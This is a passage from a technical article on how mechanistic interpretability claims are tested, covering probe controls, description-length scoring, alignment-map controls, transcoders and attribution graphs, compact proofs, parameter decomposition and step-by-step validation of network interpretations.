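*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. These labels depend on which word is present, and a hidden state may make that information easy to use. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task with random labels. Judged by selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite.

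### Charging for bits

Another proposal was to measure accuracy and complexity in the same unit. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) puts it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied this to probes. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit a probe, followed by whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions:

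total bits = bits for the probe − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the right label yᵢ for the hidden state xᵢ. A confident and correct probe leaves little to correct, but one with many precise parameters is expensive to send. Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Bits, real labels | Bits, random labels |
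|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163,000 | 267,000 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85,000 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103,000 | 612,000 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took over 100,000 more bits to encode. A second way of counting bits sends the labels in batches and retrains the probe after each batch, so the count is lower when the probe can learn the pattern from few examples. It gave similar results.

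Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem about unrestricted maps as reviving this debate, which they say probing researchers never settled. Alignment maps raise the same worry about flexibility, but they can also go wrong in another way. A probe only reads the hidden state, whereas DAS trains a map on the network's outputs after a swap, so the map can also exploit any direction that happens to control those outputs.

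A small calculation shows how counting bits would work for alignment maps. Take a hidden state of 16 numbers and two maps for the same algorithm. One is a rotation, which has 120 adjustable angles and an IIA of 90%. The other is a reversible network with, say, 5,000 parameters and an IIA of 99%. If a share q of the swaps fail, listing the failures takes about −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per swap. That is 0.469 for the rotation and 0.081 for the reversible network. The totals are:

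| Swaps | Bits per parameter | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 469 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1,429 | 40,081 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 47,860 | 48,079 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 47,380 | 28,079 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 469,956 | 120,793 |

If parameters are not counted, the reversible network scores better than the rotation. At eight bits per parameter, the rotation scores much better on 1,000 swaps, slightly better on 100,000, and worse on a million. Halving the precision reverses the result for 100,000 swaps. More refined codes set the precision of each parameter automatically, but they need a prior assumption about which parameter values are likely. No code determines how many swaps to run. Allowing a more complicated map as the data grow makes sense for someone who wants to compress or predict the results of swaps, but the algorithm that the network runs does not depend on how many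 swaps a researcher has made.

Some evidence supports the rule that maps should be simple. When Sutter and colleagues built one of two algorithms into a network, linear maps identified the right one, while maps made from reversible networks fitted both. But a parasite feature, a false match that links two unrelated directions, also needs only a linear map, so it is about as simple as a genuine variable. Simplicity is better for excluding contrived maps than for choosing between simple ones, as is the similar criterion that philosophers have proposed for physical systems.

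*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids fitting a map at all. It keeps some of a network's activations, replaces the rest with simpler mechanisms and tests the smaller model with interchange interventions. Because the translation between the two models is fixed in advance, a high IIA cannot come from a flexible map. However, a method like this starts from the network's own activations and may miss a variable that training has spread over many of them.

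### Controls for alignment maps

A third rule requires the same procedure to fail when there is nothing to find. The usual controls are untrained networks, shuffled labels and nonsense algorithms. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted Hewitt and Liang's idea to interventions, using 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each task, two sentences differ in one feature and need different next words, such as "he" and "she". Each method chooses one direction in the hidden state. Replacing one sentence's value along that direction with the other's should make the model continue the first sentence as if it had read the second.

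For the control, Arora and colleagues kept the sentences but replaced the two target words with "dog" and "give". No model has learned to write "dog" after a masculine subject and "give" after a feminine one. The team measured each effect as the change in the log odds of the two words, so zero means no effect. They then subtracted the control effect from the original effect to get selectivity.

| Method | Effect, 1B model | Selectivity, 1B model | Effect, 6.9B model | Selectivity, 6.9B model |
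|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

(Selectivity can exceed the effect because a swap sometimes moves the nonsense words the wrong way.)

DAS had by far the largest effects, but most of its advantage disappeared after its effect on the control was subtracted, and in the larger models the linear probe was more selective. The control keeps a real distinction between the sentences and attaches it to arbitrary words, as a parasite feature does. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training. They also found that DAS had some effect in an untrained 1B model.

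A control that succeeds when it should have failed shows that the procedure can produce a high score without the proposed mechanism, although the mechanism may still be present. If a true claim passes the test 95% of the time and a false one passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the claim's probability from 50% to only 51%. If false claims passed 5% of the time, a pass would raise it from 50% to 95%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether a probe has exploited spurious features.

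The control also has to resemble the false claims it is meant to rule out. An untrained network is a good check on maps that memorise but a weak one on parasite features, because it has not learned separate directions for gender and verb number that a map could link. A rotation might therefore fail on the untrained network and still find a parasite in the trained one. Testing a nonsense algorithm on the trained network is a better control for parasite features. One example is the set of swaps that changed Llama's sums by seven, as if there were a carry of that size.

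Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will let a model recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' success, but they may still rely on other shortcuts.

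### Linear encoding

Most researchers use linear maps, which is reasonable if networks encode the variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that located variables this way for arithmetic, abstract reasoning, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other tasks. There is also a theoretical reason to expect linear encoding. Neuroscientists often consider information easy for a later system to use if a weighted sum can recover it, and each layer of a neural network typically begins by taking weighted sums.

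This evidence is somewhat circular. The listed studies were all based on the assumption that linear maps would find the relevant structure if it was there. They show that many variables are encoded linearly, but they could not have found a variable that was encoded only non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing maps of different kinds instead. But if a non-linear map succeeds where a rotation fails, the variable may be encoded non-linearly, or the map may just be more flexible.

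Some networks, such as the small recurrent ones that store a symbol's position as an order of magnitude, do not fit the assumption. A GPT model trained on Othello moves is a less clear case. Researchers first reported that it represented the board non-linearly, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear representation when they tested for whether each piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. A piece's colour depends on both this ownership and whose turn it is, much like XOR, so a network can encode ownership linearly without encoding colour linearly. Whether the board is encoded linearly therefore depends on which variables the researcher uses to describe it.

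Large language models also have features that need more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues cite research on these features as evidence against linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the same research but call the features linear, because each lies in a flat subspace. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. These features would be a problem for a method that looks for a single direction, but not for DAS, which can assign several coordinates to one variable.

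### Blocks of coordinates

A more precise limit on maps comes from asking which changes of coordinates preserve the meaning of an intervention. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger start with a correct constructive abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that two kinds of change, alone or together, preserve every abstraction built on those blocks:

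- any invertible change within a block, however non-linear
- any reordering of the coordinates, as long as each concept's label moves with its block and the possible values match.

Every other invertible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

Their example of a harmful change starts with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, that hold separate yes-or-no facts. The new coordinates are y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, but reading x₁ now requires both new coordinates. Setting x₁ to 0 requires copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, instead of setting a coordinate to a constant. The strange algorithm for hierarchical equality is related to the natural one in nearly the same way, since it stores one judgement of sameness and whether the two judgements agree. The theorem gives an exact sense in which translating between these algorithms does more than rename variables.

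The guarantee concerns all possible abstractions, so a change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular one. Suppose one concept is x₁ XOR x₂ and the other is x₃ XOR x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃ mixes the blocks but leaves the first concept unchanged, because x₃ appears in it twice and cancels out.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with autoencoders, networks that encode data and reconstruct it. They trained a reference model and ten others on artificial data with two known concepts, and kept the reference and the four others that reconstructed the data accurately. They then changed one concept in the reference model by editing its block, and used fitted maps between matching blocks to transfer the edit to each of the four. The results had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with 0.007 to 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The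 experiment favoured the method because the models' design matched how the data was made and the researchers used the true concept values to identify the blocks.

The theorem suggests that linearity is only a rough proxy for keeping blocks separate. Non-linear maps are harmless if they act within a block, and even a linear map may cause problems if it mixes blocks. But the theorem assumes that the right blocks are already known. If we treated each neuron as a block, the theorem would give no guarantee for the contrived maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof, but it would give none for most of the rotations that DAS finds either, because both mix many neurons.

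## Explanations tested against the weights

The weights are an obvious place to look for the right blocks. They specify exactly how a network computes each hidden state from the one before, whereas nobody can write down everything that moves Putnam's rock from one state to the next. A researcher can therefore check whether the network's own arithmetic carries out a proposed step, instead of only checking whether some map makes the step appear.

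The weights are not divided into steps, though, and different weights can implement the same computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) notes that one can reorder a layer's neurons, or scale up the weights into a neuron and scale down the weights out of it, without changing the mechanism. Any explanation shorter than the full list of weights has to rewrite them or leave some out, which can bring back the freedom that made mappings easy to find.

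### Replacement layers

One popular way to rewrite a network is to replace its MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using many units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, which tend to respond to many unrelated things. But a transcoder may produce the same outputs as the MLP in a different way.

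Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU units per input are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, transcoders trained on this layer found almost exactly these units. Olah then added a single repeated point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), which made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that fires on p and outputs p:

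p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

If λ is 1 and b is 2, for example, this feature has the value 1 on p and 0 whenever only one of the three inputs is active. Training penalises active features, so using one feature instead of three on p lowers the penalty. The stronger the penalty and the more often p appears, the more the transcoder memorises. The original layer does nothing special with p, so the transcoder has memorised something the layer did not.

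The two mechanisms respond differently to small changes. If x₂ falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs (1, 0.9, 1), whereas the memorised feature by itself outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, shows this difference. At p, the layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorised feature's has 1s in all nine places for the first three inputs. Because a ReLU layer's Jacobian is a sum of terms built from the weights of its active neurons, matching the Jacobian is a way to match the weights. Reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change the Jacobian.

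When Olah penalised differences between the two Jacobians, the memorised feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents this result as preliminary and describes two problems. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty artificially by adding features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because when a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, its Jacobian also contains traces of the other things those neurons represent.

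Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the same comparison to language models. In 13 published transcoders, they found many features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. These "neuron features" accounted for most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian and, in late layers, around half or more of all feature activity. They were also more reproducible. Based on the paper's counts for a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with roughly 9% of the rest.

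The other features still had meaning. Some transcoder features, for instance, stood for particular two-word phrases, which single neurons rarely did. So a feature can have a clear meaning to a person reading its examples without corresponding to anything stable in the weights.

### Attribution graphs

Errors in a replacement model matter more when researchers trace a whole answer through it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the hidden state at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When these transcoders replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next word matched the original model's on about half of a set of test prompts.

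To study a particular prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference at every layer, and they fix the attention patterns at the values from the original model. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes include active features, words of the prompt, errors and possible outputs. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activity of s and w is the weight between the two features on this prompt. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. With the error terms, the replacement reproduces the original's output exactly, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the mechanisms agree.

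Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had one path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "say Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". They tested the graph by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

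This swap resembles an interchange intervention, but it is less prone to spurious matches than some. The transcoder learned its features by reconstructing MLP outputs, whereas distributed alignment search looks for any direction that gives the right answer after a swap. Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. But Ameisen and colleagues typically tried interventions at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes success easier. Some apparent confirmations are also automatic, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects on features before that layer must therefore agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

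Broader checks gave mixed results. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in the original model and the replacement, the directions of the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a long path through a graph is less certain than any one of its links.

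The graphs also leave out how the model computes where to attend. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for the correct option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat the graphs as hypotheses about the original model.

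*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a laboratory organism that stands in for another organism. It objects that if matching outputs is the only criterion, two different mechanisms with the same outputs count as equally faithful. This is a fair objection to the 50% agreement score, but it has less force against the Sacramento experiment because the answer there came from the original model.

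### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness, which *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates on a network with a known algorithm. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). A longer account of the experiment gives the weights, which the researchers set by hand. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

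g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a differs from b, one of e and f is 1, and likewise for c and d. So i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but in effect it replaced a two-step algorithm with a lookup table. All eight of its working features were in the first layer. Four recognised the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four detected that one of the pairs matched.

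We can detect the difference by intervening on the network, but not by running it on ordinary inputs. On (1, −1, 1, −1), the network has e = 1, g = 1 and i = 1. If we set e to 0 after the first layer, the network's i becomes 0, but the transcoder's answer stays at 1 because the transcoder computes it from the original inputs.

The training objective encourages this shortcut because activating another feature adds a larger penalty than letting an active one write to another layer. The usual penalty depends on the length of the vector containing all of a feature's output weights. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles that length, so the penalty at most doubles.

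Language is much harder to memorise than sixteen inputs, and the evidence from real models is indirect. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in graphs from a cross-layer transcoder came from the first two layers, whereas in graphs from ordinary transcoders they grew steadily with depth. We would expect this difference if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but nobody knows the true circuits for those prompts. This weakness does not undermine the Dallas result, because a transcoder that skipped steps would have hidden the Texas step instead of adding it.

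### Proofs of accuracy

An explanation can also be tested without training a replacement. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how much it helps in proving that the network is accurate. They use an explanation to design a program C that reads a network's weights M and returns a number, and they prove that for every network of the same design

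C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

A good explanation should give a strong guarantee after little computation. Both measures matter because running the network on every possible input gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding, and a program that always returns zero is very short but guarantees nothing.

Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and worked out the algorithm by inspecting the weights. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a single 10 outweighs three 9s, with about 53% of the attention.

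| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Treat the network's pathways separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the worst case | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof relies on attention taking weighted averages. To show that the network is right on (12, 40, 7, 23), the proof only has to check simpler sequences that keep the largest number and the last one and fill the other places with numbers from the original, such as (12, 40, 12, 23) and (7, 40, 7, 23). This reduces the work by a factor of about four million. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of a number, so it can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

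The last two rows differ in how they handle this worst case. Suppose two quantities both depend on y, and a proof needs the lowest value of their sum. Taking the lowest value of each separately may use two different values of y, but in the real network both quantities share the same y. The better proof first separates out the part that varies most with y, which reduces this error.

A proof is in effect an ablation with the worst possible replacement values. It must hold for every value that its explanation does not rule out, whereas a faithfulness score depends on which values the researcher picks. This also makes a proof a strict test of contrived alignment maps. If a map worked like a lookup table, checking its entries would require running the network on each input, so the map would save no computation.

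Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the guarantee measures how faithful the explanation is. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on size, which is only approximately true. At the same proof length, the guarantees tended to be higher for networks where this approximation was more accurate.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A hundred errors, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, typically add up to about 10 in one direction or the other, but they can add up to 100. Without a reason why the errors cancel, a proof must allow for 100. When the researchers simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They also found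 no way to shorten the part of the proof about copying, even though "it copies what it attends to" sounds like a complete description.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation found by any other method. Such proofs helped settle the dispute over group multiplication. But even a proof that gives a good guarantee supports only the facts about the weights that it uses, so it would equally support two algorithms that both rely on those facts.

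### Weights as sums of parts

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of an algorithm in the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. This method writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each as large as the network, and trains them so that only a few are needed on any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduces a successor that needs less memory.

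Requiring the parts to add up to the weights does not by itself exclude arbitrary explanations. Take a network that multiplies its input by 2, and three training inputs. We can write its one weight as

2 = 2 + 2 + 2 − 4

and declare that the first input uses only the first part, the second input only the second, and the third only the third. The parts add up correctly and each input gets the right answer, but the decomposition is only a list of the training inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give a general version of this construction, which works for any network. It is a triviality argument about weights instead of states.

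Their remedy is to require that removing any combination of the supposedly unused parts leaves the output unchanged. In the example, leaving the second part switched on for the first input gives a weight of 4 and the wrong answer, so the decomposition fails. The stricter rule also counts two parts that cancel each other out as used, because removing only one of them changes the output, even though removing both does not.

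Nobody can test every combination in a real network. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use random combinations along with ones that a search has chosen to do as much damage as possible. They write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + Δ

where each term reads one direction of the hidden state (v) and writes another (u), and Δ is a small remainder. A second network predicts which terms are needed at each word.

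They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 working terms, of which an average of 205 were needed at each word. With all the terms switched on, the model was almost as good as the original. With the unneeded terms partly removed at random, it was about as good as the original had been after 27% of its training. With only the needed terms kept, it was about as good as the original had been after 8% to 12% of its training.

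The decomposition did less well against the search for damaging combinations. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing certain supposedly unneeded terms completely changes the model's predictions. The condition that excludes lookup tables therefore holds only against a weak search.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable. An extensive search can combine tiny amounts of interference from parts that play almost no role, which would disqualify explanations that seem right. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals a researcher might realistically make, but they have no definite threshold. Researchers still have to choose one, much as they have to choose how complicated an alignment map may be, although here they can at least measure how much effort the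 search takes.

The researchers also tried using a term to change the model's behaviour. They took a term that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as ":", and changed its output so that the model was more likely to continue with "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than this edit. With only ten examples, fine-tuning caused less disturbance nearby but more across other text. The researchers say they chose a favourable case.

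Even a perfect decomposition would not amount to an algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues trace which terms influence which others, but acknowledge that this does not give the function by which one term determines the next. The influence graph alone is therefore not enough to compute the model's output. On a hierarchical equality problem, for example, the graph might show that two terms influence a third without showing that the third computes whether they agree.

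### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, start with a complete program and compare each of its steps with part of the network. They need two translations. One, α, turns activations into the program's symbols, and the other, γ, turns symbols back into activations. A valid interpretation must satisfy four axioms with an error rate of at most ε:

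1. **Prefix equivalence:** after each step, the network's translated state equals the state of the program run from the beginning.
2. **Component equivalence:** each step of the program, starting from the network's translated state, gives the network's next translated state.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** if the program performs all steps up to some point and the network finishes the run, the output does not change.
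4. **Component replaceability:** if the program performs only one step, the output does not change.

The first and third axioms are needed because small errors in separate steps can accumulate. Unlike interchange-intervention accuracy, the first two axioms compare internal states directly.

They tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is true if x₁ is. Their formulas had ten clauses like the two in parentheses and five variables, so there were only 32 ways to assign truth values. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to their interpretation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula under various assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

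They described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron fires if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The detailed version uses decision trees, in which some assignments can make a neuron less active.

| Description of the neurons | Internal state wrong | Output changed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

(These are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.)

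Someone who looked only at outputs would choose the simple version, although it describes the neurons less accurately. Because the network makes errors, a program that solved every formula correctly would disagree with it on about 0.24% of them, so the simple version's 0.29% disagreement may show little more than that it solves the task. The gap between the internal scores also looks larger than it is, because a state counts as wrong if any of its 34 neurons is wrong. If the neurons' errors were independent, the two error rates would be about 1.1% and 0.6% per neuron.

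Researchers still have some freedom in how they translate between the program and the network. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as "on" if its activation is above 0.5, but they set the activation to 2 when translating "on" back. Without this amplification, the output changed for up to 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists. The program's symbols therefore control the network reliably only at an activation strength chosen for that purpose.

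Grouping states matters even more in their second case, a published account of how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The account passed every axiom without error when they treated internal states as equal if those states had the same effect on the later steps of both the program and the network. When they instead rounded the values in the second step to one decimal place, the states never matched. The first rule reasonably ignores differences that have no effect, but it also makes the comparison of internal states depend on outputs again. Philosophers had the same difficulty in deciding which physical states could share a label.

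### Networks with known programs

All of these tests would be easier to judge if researchers knew what the network was doing, so some start with a known program. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, contains transformers trained with interchange interventions so that chosen parts play the roles of a known program's variables. Researchers can then apply an interpretability method to such a network and check whether it recovers the program.

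A failure on a known program is usually more informative than a success. The Boolean network showed that a cross-layer transcoder can match every output and still skip a step. A success shows that a method works when the network has the structure the method is designed to find, and compiled networks have unusually tidy structure. This may be why compiled circuits passed the strict tests of Shi and colleagues and the GPT-2 circuits did not. Either the GPT-2 circuits are poor explanations or the tests require a tidiness that ordinary training does not produce, and we cannot tell which from the compiled networks.

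Networks trained to follow a program resemble ordinary networks more closely, because gradient descent chooses their weights. But they are also trained to match the program under intervention, whereas an ordinary network is trained only to produce good outputs, which doesn't require it to keep one variable separate from another.

*Sparse Transformer* studies a small language model trained on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time, so the vectors that make up each MLP's output are known exactly. The researchers trained a transcoder on one layer and gave it the correct number of units and the correct number active. It reproduced the MLP's output with a normalised error of only 1%, but even with these advantages its output vectors were substantially wrong. The average cosine similarity between a true output vector and the nearest one in the transcoder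 was 0.709, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the output without seeing the MLP's input, reached only 0.465.

This model processes real language, but knowing its units is not enough to know its algorithm. Ordinary models also do not limit their neurons in this way. The researchers trained a conventional, dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each neuron in the dense MLP mixed about 150 of the original units. A method that finds the units in the sparse model may therefore fail to find them in the dense copy.
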